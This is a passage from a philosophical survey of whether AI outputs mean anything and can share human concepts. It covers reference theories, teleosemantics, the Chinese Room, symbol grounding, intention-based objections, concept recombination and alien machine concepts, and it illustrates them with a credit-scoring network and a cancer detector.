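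That reply concerns what Nikhil Mahant's review of Cappelen and Dever identifies as the book's essential premise, that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human statements. The book tries to explain how the outputs could have those contents, so a reader who doubts that they do will want a separate argument. Another review, Mścisławski's *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?* (2022), instead emphasizes how many philosophical frameworks the book tries out on AI.

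### Naming Lucie and calling her a risk

Anchoring could at best explain how an output comes to stand for high risk. To represent Lucie as a high risk, SmartCredit must also refer to Lucie and attribute high risk to her.

For the first task, Cappelen and Dever borrow from Gareth Evans, who thought speakers keep something like a file on each person they can talk about. The file is about whoever most of its information came from, even if much of that information is false. SmartCredit's data on Lucie can be about her in the same way, because her bank account and her posts produced most of it. If the data gives the wrong age, it is still about Lucie, not about someone else of that age. If a thief had been using her accounts for years, it might be unclear whether the file was about her or the thief.

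Applying a property to something is called predication. Some philosophers regard it as an act by a speaker, which is hard to extend to a network that may not act at all. Cappelen and Dever instead propose that SmartCredit's output predicates high risk of Lucie if doing so is the output's function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts have survived. Similarly, the function of a network's output depends on why designers and training made it as it is.

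Teleosemantics explains content through functions of this kind. The best-known version comes from Ruth Millikan, whose standard example is the honeybee dance. As Grindrod describes it, the dance has the function of getting other bees to respond in a certain way, and it works because features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location. If there is no nectar at the corresponding location, the dance is wrong. A function alone is not enough for content. A heart has a function but represents nothing, because pumping blood does not depend on any such correspondence between the heart and the world.

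Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have applied this approach to AI. According to Rhee's summary in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they hold that an internal state refers to something in the world if it has the right causal and informational connection to that thing and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying information about it.

SmartCredit probably meets the first condition for creditworthiness, at least if its scores rise and fall with people's ability to repay. Whether it meets the second is less clear. Training kept the weights that brought its scores closer to the assessors' scores, so their function seems to be predicting assessors, but the designers' aim of measuring creditworthiness is evidence that their function is to do that instead. The theory does suggest a way to strengthen the case that SmartCredit has the concept. If the bank tested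 each new version against what borrowers went on to repay, and kept only the versions that did best, the surviving weights would exist partly because they predicted repayment.

### Chatbots and text predictors

A large language model is a network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin used a functional theory to distinguish such models from chatbots built for a task, although both take in and produce only text.

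To diagnose and advise patients well, a chatbot built for that purpose would have to keep track of a patient's rash, skin and temperature, so it would probably contain states with the function of carrying information about those things. A pure language model is built to continue text. As Grindrod puts Butlin's reasoning, this task concerns only relations between words, so the model need only represent words. It can answer "Richard I" when asked which king came before John because sentences to that effect are common, without representing any kings. People can use a text predictor to diagnose rashes, just as they can use a dictionary to hold a door open, but Butlin replies that only the purposes that shaped a thing count towards its content.

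Butlin holds that a system that represents a rash has the concept of one only if it can also recombine what it represents. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and that a rash is itchy, it must also be able to represent that an ankle is itchy. To explain how the system's concept could be the same as the human one, he relies on the kind of externalism that Burge and Putnam defended. If a chatbot calls a felt-pen mark a tattoo, and changes how it uses the word after a patient corrects it, it is deferring to other speakers much as Burge's patient defers to the doctor. On this view, a machine that has never seen skin could share the human concept of a tattoo.

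The distinction looks less sharp once developers train a language model further, as they do with nearly every model they release as a chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training can give a model functions that concern the world. For example, people may rate its answers for truth, and developers then adjust the weights to make answers like those rated true more likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt with a worked example can set a standard of correctness beyond plausible text, and that a model can pick up such standards from its training text in narrow areas, such as the rules of a game.

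Grindrod is not persuaded, because a model could learn to predict an artificial language very well even if its words referred to nothing, so prediction by itself doesn't connect a model with the world. Grindrod considers the later stage relatively marginal. Prediction produced most of the abilities that make people wonder whether these models mean anything, and it would be odd if a small adjustment afterwards determined whether they had content.

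It may not be so odd for a small part of training to matter this much. Cutting the notches is a small part of making a key, but the notches determine which lock it fits. Later training also plays a larger role than it did when Grindrod wrote in 2024, because developers now train models far more on tasks with results they can check, such as writing code that has to run.

It is more useful to ask what function the later training gives a model. If developers reward a model when raters approve of its answers, its only function may be to produce answers that raters approve of. SmartCredit has the same problem with its assessors. We would have more reason to attribute the concept of cancer to a medical chatbot trained against biopsy results than to one trained on readers' impressions of its replies. Butlin's distinction still applies on this view, but it separates models by training history rather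 than by type of product. The same model could have functions that concern working code and none that concern cancer. Grindrod notes that Butlin has modified his position since 2021.

### Borrowed words

Mandelkern and Linzen approach language models without relying on functions. They compare Luke's text message about Peano with a trail of ants in the sand that happens to spell the same sentence. The ants' trail means nothing. Luke knows almost nothing about Peano, but his text has meaning because he got the name from a community whose use of it traces back to Peano.

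A common argument against language models is that they receive only strings of symbols, and that strings alone do not determine what the symbols refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings in the training text, unlike the ants' trail, were written by people to talk about things. That history connects the strings with those things, even if the model has no access to it. Whether the model's own words refer then depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers, as Luke does. Mandelkern and Linzen count its fluent use of language as some evidence that it does, but leave the matter open. Cappelen and Dever think the standard versions of externalism are too biased towards humans to apply to AI without changes, but Mandelkern and Linzen find them fairly convincing for language models as they stand.

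Their most striking example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends messages from his brainwaves. He eventually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and the same false sentence about Peano. Most people would probably agree that he is referring to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference does not require seeing or touching anything, but it is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is a human who clearly wants things and means to communicate.

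Intentions are the main obstacle for this approach. Luke shows that a speaker need not intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs. A weaker requirement is that the speaker intend, perhaps without thinking about it, to use the word as the community does. Small children meet that requirement, ants do not, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses the point by noting that Kripke himself thought a speaker must intend to defer to others in order to borrow a word's reference from them.

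Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, tries to do without such intentions. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states like ours and argues that their words refer all the same, because training preserves the reference that the words had in the original texts. The argument starts with names and extends to words for natural and social kinds, which would presumably include "cancer" and "mortgage". Critics have attacked it from several sides:

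- *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025) argues that relying on the causal theory of reference makes Koch's case needlessly controversial. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the causal theory and criticises the alternative on offer, which draws on J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words.
- *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication at all. It allows that the outputs can be true or false anyway, and looks to the intentions behind the model's design to explain how.
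- Baggio and Murphy reply to Mandelkern and Linzen as internalists, who hold that meaning depends on what is inside the speaker. If they are right, the history of a word cannot do the work that this whole approach requires of it.

Grindrod thinks much of the dispute comes from applying theories of how thoughts get their content, which suit language models poorly. Theories of how words get their content may suit them well, since a speaker of an existing language can rely on meanings that other people have established. One such theory, from Evans's later work, treats a name as part of a public practice with producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the person named and so can add new information, while consumers only store and use what has reached them. Everyone alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it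 uses. As evidence that models have stored the relevant information, Grindrod cites experiments in which models trained only to predict text could often tell whether a name belonged to a person, a place or an organisation.

Evans thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice. Grindrod drops this condition and argues that Evans needed it mainly to settle which of several people with the same name a speaker has in mind. Other facts, such as how the conversation continues, might settle that.

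Millikan's theory of language relies even less on the speaker's mental state. People keep reproducing a word or a type of sentence because its effects are useful to both speaker and hearer. Sentences that state facts, for instance, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A word has its meaning on a given occasion if its usefulness helps to explain why it appeared. Usefulness does not help to explain the words in the ants' trail, and it explains very little about the output of a crude program that chooses each word based only on the one before. Grindrod argues that it does help to explain what a large model writes, because the model has learned from a vast record of when and where people found each word worth using. This is plausible, though a model learns from that record all at once, which is quite unlike how people keep a word in use.

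Rhee points out that even if a model's words inherit their reference, the inheritance does not explain how the model uses that reference. "Paris" can be traced back to a city in France and to another in Texas, and a model has to use the right associations in each context. Rhee thinks it can do this because training turns the relations between words in human writing into stable numerical relations inside the model. Rhee considers the resulting reference derivative because it depends on people who deal with the world directly.

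If a chatbot's words inherit their reference from human use, then "cancer" refers to cancer when the chatbot writes "this could be cancer", and the sentence is true or false depending on the patient. But Mandelkern and Linzen claim this only for the words, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything. To share the human concept, the model must have a concept of cancer, and using a word with the right history does not guarantee that.

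This approach applies even less to SmartCredit, because it never learned any words. Its designers chose to print "high risk" next to certain outputs, and the phrase has its ordinary English meaning however the network produced those outputs, just as it would if they had painted it on one side of a coin. The printed verdict on Lucie can therefore be false, and she can dispute it. Whether the score behind it is also about credit risk depends on what the network's training anchored the score to, or what function training gave it.

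## Is it impossible for a machine to have our concepts?

Training, function and borrowed words could each explain how an output comes to be about credit risk, but only if a machine's outputs can mean anything. Some philosophers and linguists deny that they can, because they think meaning requires something machines lack, such as understanding, contact with the world or a life in which the concept matters. If they are right, SmartCredit's score is not about anything, and better labels would not change that.

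### The Chinese Room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story.

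Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied with a thought experiment. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with stacks of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify symbols only by their shape and tell him which ones to hand out in response to which others. To the people outside, the symbols going in are stories and questions, and the symbols coming out are answers as good as a native speaker's. Yet he does not understand any Chinese. A computer following the same rules has nothing more to go on than he does, so it does not understand Chinese either. He concludes that running a program is never enough, by itself, for understanding.

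Critics answered that the man is only one part of a larger system, which includes the rule book and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This doesn't settle the matter, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks, so the system inside the man might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle's better point is that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that its answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough.

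Other critics wanted to put the computer inside a robot with a camera and legs. Searle answered that some of his symbols might then come from the camera, and others might move the legs, without his knowing it. He also noted that by adding causal connections with the world, these critics had given up the claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient for understanding.

Externalists can make the same concession without changing their view. They never held that SmartCredit's program gives its score content, since they think the same arithmetic with a different history could be about something else. Searle's conclusion is about programs by themselves, and it leaves open what a history of training might add. He would surely deny that training adds understanding, and he may be right. But a word can refer to something its user barely understands, as Luke's text about Peano shows. Luke does at least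 understand the rest of his sentence, so his case does not fully answer Searle.

Searle also thought that machines could think, since he counted brains as machines. He considered it an empirical question whether other materials could do what brains do.

### Symbol grounding

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how a computer's symbols could have a meaning of their own, not just one for the people who read them. His example is someone who tries to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words that need defining.

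Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It copes with small talk, but when the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give useful advice, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller think a model that learns only from text is in the same position. Language models now give good practical advice, so the example has turned out to be a poor prediction. But the argument about meaning does not depend on that prediction, because on this view the octopus could give excellent advice about sticks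 and still mean nothing by the word.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that people use "grounding" for several different things. A word might be connected with sights and movements, with other words, with a store of knowledge, or with what speakers have agreed to mean by it. These all connect one representation with another, so they don't explain how any representation connects with the world. Harnad's problem calls for that connection, which is reference. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that the problem calls for reference but thinks it remains unsolved.

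To separate reference from the senses, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. Millions of people have one from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of their recordings. It would connect the word "apple" with the look, taste and weight of apples. But it would have no more direct contact with apples than a text model has, because both learn from records of people's dealings with the world. If lack of direct contact prevents reference, adding pictures and sounds to the training data does not help.

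Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indirect contact with a thing is enough to meet one of the two conditions in their theory. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it because other people have told them about it. A language model is one more link in that chain. The other condition is that the model's internal states have the function of carrying information about uranium. The chain alone does not give them that function, but training may. Their clearest example is models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. Their blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* explains that such models can develop internal states that track the positions on the board, and that these states affect the moves the models produce.

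Harnad was not convinced that text alone can give a model our concepts. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), he agrees that most words get their meaning through other words, and estimates that about 1,000 words with a direct connection to the world would be enough to define the rest of a dictionary. But a speaker has to ground those 1,000 words by recognising and handling the things they name. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, could learn from sighted people because she had grounded enough words in her own experience. Similarly, a person who has never seen uranium can understand a description of it because they have handled metal and stones, which a text model has not.

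Harnad is right that a chain of testimony has to start with someone who has dealt with the thing itself, but it is less clear why everyone further along the chain needs to have done so too. His requirement seems to be about what words mean to the machine, and a word can refer to uranium without meaning much to whoever uses it. He thinks a robot that can recognise and handle things might meet this requirement. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that learn to control robots from images, joint positions and records of actions. Some of these models' internal states persist through training because they help a robot succeed.

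Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different difficulty for the view that only models trained on human feedback can refer. Suppose a model is already so good that this further training changes none of its weights. On this view, the model refers after the training, but an exact copy that skipped it does not. Søgaard finds this absurd. Externalists already accept that identical speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can refer to different things because their surroundings differ. But the two models differ only in whether they went through a procedure that had no effect, and it is hard to believe that this determines whether a model can refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière can partly avoid the problem because they think predicting text may sometimes be enough for reference.

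Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory may also attribute content to too many systems. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the blog post, asks how language models differ from the simple controllers that engineers tune to keep machines running steadily. Searle thought that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs must be false. But Coelho Mollo and Millière attribute only content to models, and they deny that content implies a mind, understanding or consciousness. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Reference is quite useful to a bank or a clinic, because it means that an output can be wrong about the thing it refers to, such as cancer.

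### Meaning without intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that words have meaning on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the first claim using an example of an ambiguous word. Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention determines what her words mean, even when no listener could have guessed it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend this to all words. Any string of sounds could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker must somehow pick out the conventions of one language.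 The intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and what she says depends on which concept leads her to speak.

Their case for the second claim relies partly on how language models process text. A model first splits text into fragments, which developers choose for efficiency and which often do not match units of meaning. It then assigns each fragment a list of numbers, called a vector. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for the animal or the equipment, so nothing in the model could function as Sita's two concepts. They add that training teaches a model only to predict fragments, so any intention it had would be to predict the next one.

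A model has a single vector for "bat" only at the start of the process. Each layer then adjusts that vector to fit the surrounding words, so by the later layers "bat" has one vector in a passage about caves and another in a passage about cricket. These differences affect what the model writes next, which is quite like having two concepts. Reading text in fragments is not a serious obstacle either, since people read English through letters, which have no meaning. And the purpose of a training process need not be the only purpose of what it produces. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but they intend to do many other things. None of this establishes that models have intentions, but the reasons for ruling them out look weak.

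Hattiangadi and Schoubye also answer the externalists. They argue that the general intention Mandelkern and Linzen think might be enough would not settle what "bat" means, because the community uses the word in both senses. Cappelen and Dever suggest that a file is about its main source. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad", whose main source might be the boxer Muhammad Ali. If the model then told a customer called Muhammad his credit score, it would be talking about the boxer. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the relevant source is the one supplying the information in use at the time, which here is the customer's bank records.

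Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose language has exactly the same patterns as English but quite different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models do not respond to meaning. But Putnam's Twin Earth example has the same structure. In it, two people are the same internally but refer to different liquids when they say "water". Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept externalism about reference, so they cannot conclude that a model's words have no reference just because the two models are the same internally.

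Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain how people can learn so much from AI outputs even if the outputs are meaningless. A reader treats the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and picks the interpretation likely to be most informative. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that bats can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and false. Cappelen and Dever use a similar principle to work out what outputs actually mean, whereas Hattiangadi and Schoubye use it only to explain which meaning it is useful to pretend an output has.

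It hardly matters who is right in the bat example, but it matters more when two readings are both useful. If a bank's chatbot calls Lucie "high risk", one loan officer might read this as "will default" and another as "will be unprofitable". On the ersatz view, neither has misunderstood it, because there was nothing to understand. The bank would have to choose a reading and test the outputs against it, which a careful bank would do anyway.

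### Words that externalism may not cover

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, accept part of Mandelkern and Linzen's argument. They think it important that readers can call the errors in a chatbot's biography of Peano false, which readers could not do if "Peano" referred to nobody. But they believe the argument works only for names and terms for natural kinds, such as "water". The history of the word "democracy" does not lead back to an object that someone once pointed at. Words like "here" and "us" depend on a speaker with a location and companions, and it is unclear where a language model is.

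Their objection applies to some terms in this debate more than others. "Cancer" is fairly close to a natural kind term, although it covers many diseases. "Creditworthy" is more like "democracy", since it depends on human institutions. But externalism about such words does not require an object to point at. Someone who believes that every contract must be in writing is mistaken about contracts, because lawyers and courts settle what the word applies to. Burge made the same argument about arthritis. So the objection succeeds for "here" and "us", but seems much weaker for "creditworthy".

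Baggio and Murphy also claim, more radically, that only people refer to things, never words, and that people do so through their internal models of the world. They doubt that people have contact with the external world in the way Mandelkern and Linzen suppose. If people lack that contact too, its absence does not distinguish machines from them. The difference would have to lie in the internal models, and Baggio and Murphy think that language models lack the cognitive systems needed to give most words their meaning.

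### Recombining concepts

Evans, whose idea of mental files Cappelen and Dever adapted, also proposed a test for having concepts, called the Generality Constraint, which is a general form of Butlin's requirement about rashes and ankles. Anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. Evans reasoned that thinking that Lucie is a poor risk, for example, draws on two separate abilities, one for thinking about her and one for thinking about poor risks. If the thinker could never use one ability without the other, there would be no reason to say that they had two concepts instead of one fixed reaction. Some philosophers exempt odd combinations, such as the thought that Lucie is a prime number.

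SmartCredit passes half of this test because it can apply one property, creditworthiness, to anyone. It fails the other half because that is the only property it can apply. It cannot classify Lucie as generous or tall, suppose that she is a bad credit risk and work out what would follow, or deny that all bad credit risks are poor. Examining its neurons might reveal states that stand for late payments or low income, and some of these might combine in limited ways. On its face, though, SmartCredit can sort people by creditworthiness but cannot reason about it, so by Evans's standard it does not have the concept.

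This may be a smaller problem for the bank than it seems. A honeybee's dance represents where the nectar is, and can be wrong about it, although the bee presumably cannot recombine the dance's parts into thoughts about other subjects. Likewise, SmartCredit's score could represent creditworthiness even if SmartCredit has no concept of creditworthiness. The bank could then still count the score's errors, though SmartCredit could not give Lucie its reasons.

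Language models look far better on this test, because they can write a sensible sentence about almost any combination of subjects. They could be repeating sentences they have seen, but Søgaard argues that models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to find general patterns. There is also some direct evidence from an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe. Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds out of text characters and gave models a few examples of how words such as "left" and "north" applied to them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply related words that had not appeared in the examples, and it could also handle rotated grids. This is a modest kind of recombination, in a model that dates from 2020.

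*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) reports less flattering results. It starts from the observation that a short exam can test a person's grasp of a concept only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a student who answers the key questions correctly has usually understood. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, correct answers to the same questions are poor evidence that a model understands. The paper calls a model's understanding "Potemkin", after the fake villages of Russian legend, when the model answers the key questions correctly but then fails in ways that no human who understood the concept would.

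"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model had to define a concept, then use it by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. After a correct definition, the average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks, on a scale where 0 means no errors and 1 means no better than chance. Guessing between two possible answers gives 50% errors, so a rate of 0.55 means that about 28% of the classifications were wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained correctly which lines must rhyme in an ABAB poem, filled a gap with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme.

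These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the basic worry may remain. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) still finds that models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and suggests that these patterns reveal something essential to what people mean by "concept".

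How damaging this is depends on what having a concept requires. People also define things correctly and then misapply the definitions. Physics students can recite that every force has an equal and opposite reaction, but still insist that a lorry pushes harder on a car than the car pushes back. Their teachers conclude that the students understand forces badly, not that they are talking about something else. Potemkin failures are likewise evidence that a model has a poor conception of something and is unreliable on some tasks. They are weaker evidence that the model's word "rhyme" doesn't refer to rhyme. They are, however, a reason not to infer from a chatbot's good definition of malignancy that it can recognise a malignant mole.

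### Concepts and ways of life

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that words get their meaning from what people do with them. If a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one, the assistant has understood the word. The words "pain" and "guilt" are tied to more complicated behaviour. Children learn to say "it hurts" where they would once have cried, and other people respond by comforting them. A person who is guilty may apologise, make amends or go to prison. A program does none of these things, so on a view of this kind it uses the word "guilt" without understanding it, like someone who moves a chess piece without knowing that there is a game.

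Donald Davidson reached a related conclusion with a different argument. He argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it grasps that beliefs can be mistaken, and that it can learn this only by comparing its responses with another creature's responses to the same object. He accepted that Swampman, the accidental copy of a human being, would therefore not mean anything by his words, since he had never learned them in this way.

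A person can have the concept of cancer without having suffered from it, and a biopsy detects cancer without detecting suffering. A chatbot that cannot fear death may have a poor idea of what a diagnosis is like for a patient, which is a serious failing if it talks to patients, but its word "cancer" could still refer to the disease. Guilt is a harder case because the word can mean either a feeling or having done wrong. A system with no feelings could in principle judge whether a defendant committed a burglary, but it would presumably have at most second-hand knowledge of remorse.

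The objection is more convincing as a claim about new cases. John McDowell, drawing on Wittgenstein, argued that an outsider who did not share a community's moral concerns could not work out how its members would apply a word such as "cruel" to new situations, because the cases have nothing in common except in the light of those concerns. If he is right, a system that learned "high risk" or "deserves blame" from old cases might match people's verdicts for years and then diverge from them when circumstances changed. People can test whether it does. In this form, the objection concerns how far a record of success can be trusted, and does not show that a machine cannot share the concept.

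In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever go much further than the claim that AI outputs have content, and argue that advanced language models such as ChatGPT understand, know, believe, want and intend things. They set aside whether the models are conscious. Their argument begins with ordinary descriptions of what these systems do, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Answering a question, they argue, normally requires knowing something, which involves believing it, and making a suggestion is an action, which involves intentions. They reject arguments that a system cannot think because it is "just" predicting words, since describing the low-level process does not rule out a higher-level description. To the objection that models lack something needed for cognition, such as a body or contact with the world, they reply that either models have it or cognition does not require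 it.

Much depends on the starting claim that a chatbot answers questions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that it does not literally do so, and that people only pretend it does. Cappelen and Dever reject this, because people who say that ChatGPT answered them do not seem to be pretending or speaking loosely. That is a fair account of how people talk, but ordinary speech can be mistaken, as it was when people said that the sun moved round the earth. The steps from answering to knowing and believing also generalise from human beings, in whom these abilities occur together. Potemkin failures are a reason to doubt that they occur together in the same way in machines. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are fallible too, which is true, but these failures are supposed to be ones that people do not make.

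### Which machines and which people the arguments exclude

The arguments about text mostly do not apply to a system such as SmartCredit or a mole classifier, because its inputs come from bank accounts or photographs of skin. A mole classifier, at least, also does some of the recognising that Harnad asks for. The argument from intentions does not apply to the system's printed labels, because the designers chose the words, or to the score behind them, because the score is not a use of language. The more serious objections to a narrow classifier concern recombination and ways of life. They are reasons to deny that it has a concept, but not to deny that its output can be true or false.

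The position is nearly reversed for language models, which recombine words easily but are directly subject to the arguments from grounding and intentions. Those arguments apply most strongly to a model trained only to predict text. Searle's argument applies to either kind of system if someone claims it understands, but few people would claim that of SmartCredit.

Some of these requirements would exclude some humans too. Davidson's argument implies that babies have no thoughts, and Evans's test may imply that they have no concepts. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and others seem never to feel guilt, but they learn the words "pain" and "guilt" and can say true and false things with them. They could not do this if having the concept required having the experience. A defender of the way-of-life argument can reply that these people borrow the concepts from a community in which most members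 have the experience, and that they share enough of the community's life to do so. That seems right, but the objection to machines then depends on how much of a community's life a borrower must share.

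## Could a machine use concepts that humans do not have?

If training can anchor an output to a property, that property could be one that people have no word for. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) imagine a community where people have started to die younger and nobody can work out why. Researchers use a data-mining program to search for patterns in the community's medical records, weather reports, court rulings, social media posts and traffic data. The program picks out one crucial factor and identifies some instances of it: several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure.

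The factor might be a known parasite that thrives in certain weather. It might be a disease nobody had noticed, in which case doctors would only have to name it. But it might be a cause that cuts across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing they were looking for. The system would then have an alien concept, which is a machine concept that no existing human word or phrase expresses.

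Cappelen and Dever add that a system could print English words while expressing something else. Even if the printed phrase "high risk" has its ordinary meaning, the score behind it could stand for a property that English cannot describe. An alien concept would be easier to miss here than in the data-mining case because the label looks familiar.

Some philosophers would reply that a good enough interpreter can always find a translation by working out which beliefs and desires would make sense of what a speaker does. Cappelen and Dever answer that an interpreter might find no human category that sorts things as the machine does, and that a program may have no beliefs or desires to work from. But their own tie-breaker favours the reading that gives interpreters the most knowledge, which is a difficulty for them because people learn little from a reading they cannot grasp.

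### Grue and stranger possibilities

Eklund points out that Cappelen and Dever use "alien" for three different things: odd predicates, sentences with unfamiliar parts, and outputs that are neither true nor false.

The standard example of an odd predicate is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future time, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Let the time be the start of 2030:

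| Emerald | Green? | Grue? |
|---|---|---|
| Green, first observed in 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Green, first observed in 2031 | Yes | No |
| Blue, first observed in 2031 | No | Yes |

Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. But someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue will disagree about the colour of an emerald dug up in 2031.

Grue can be defined in English, so it is not an alien concept. But a predicate of the same kind could be far too long for anyone to state. One for borrowers might cover people who moved house twice in a year and post online mostly at night, people over 50 with exactly one store card, and thousands of other groups with nothing obvious in common. Eklund finds it rather obvious that a language could contain predicates too grue-like for people to understand easily, but prefers to reserve "alien" for deeper differences.

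One deeper difference would be a language whose sentences are not built from names and predicates. Examples are hard to find, because a language can look strange and still be built from them. For instance, a community could easily use "Socrates Plato", which is not an English sentence, to say that Socrates is Plato. Eklund also considers the possibility that a language model's sentences look like English but have a different underlying structure, because the model learned them without whatever inborn capacity for language humans have. Eklund calls this speculation and sees many problems with it.

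The remaining possibility is that a machine's output has no truth conditions, which are the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. For example, Cappelen and Dever suggest that a language model's sentences might express only constraints on probabilities. Eklund believes that languages with both of these deeper differences are possible, mainly because he thinks the arguments against them fail, but no one has produced a convincing example.

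For a credit or cancer classifier, an odd predicate is by far the most plausible of the three. Such a system attributes one property to one person or image, which is a familiar form of statement. A result such as "73% likely to be malignant" is a little different, because a single patient's outcome cannot show it to be true or false, but weather forecasters make statements like that every day. The properties a network uses need only fit its training labels, so they may not have short English descriptions. Cappelen and Dever think an image classifier might detect some very complicated relation among pixels, and cite as evidence the tiny changes to an image that can fool a classifier but not a person.

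### A cancer detector that changes its own categories

An alien concept could also develop gradually in a system that started with a human one. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a cancer detector that first learns from labelled cases. Its designers then let it search new cases for further patterns and adjust its own categories. Eventually its classifications conflict with many of the original labels.

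The detector may have become better at detecting cancer than the doctors who wrote the labels. It may have found a medically deeper category, if "cancer" lumps together different conditions and separates similar ones. Doctors once diagnosed "dropsy", a swelling from excess fluid, and later learned that it could come from a failing heart, kidneys or liver. Or the detector may have drifted to tracking a set of blood chemistry features of no medical interest.

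To find out why the cancer detector disagrees with them, doctors would have to follow the patients, because counting the disagreements does not reveal the reason. Suppose the detector flags 100 people doctors had cleared. If 60 of them develop cancer within five years, compared with 2 in 100 similar people without a flag, the detector has probably become better at detecting cancer. If hardly any develop cancer but 60 respond to the same drug or suffer the same organ damage, it may have found a deeper category. If the 100 fare no differently from anyone else, it has probably drifted.

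That last conclusion is the least certain, because a deeper category might affect only something nobody thought to measure. Five years is also a long wait, and the detector may have changed again by then, so the hospital would need to keep a copy of each version. If doctors treat everyone the detector flags, they may never learn who would have fallen ill without treatment.

After a cancer detector drifts, its output may or may not still mean "cancer". If the original training fixed that meaning permanently, the detector is now making mistakes about cancer, but if later adjustments changed the meaning, it may be correctly identifying something that is of no use. Cappelen and Dever observe that the same puzzle arises for a human researcher who keeps using the word "cancer" while their research drifts. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until speakers decide how to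 interpret these systems.

A hospital needs an answer sooner, because researchers tested its cancer treatments on people who met doctors' current definition of cancer. If the detector has started detecting a deeper category and a doctor still reads its output as "cancer", patients may get chemotherapy that nobody has tested on people like them.

### The bank's adviser

Designers can also lose track of a program's concepts by giving it a very broad goal. Cappelen and Dever imagine a bank that switches from training its loan program on which borrowers defaulted to training it on the bank's overall financial health. Profits rise, and the chief executive asks what the program looks for in an applicant. Someone might answer that it detects loans that will improve the bank's finances.

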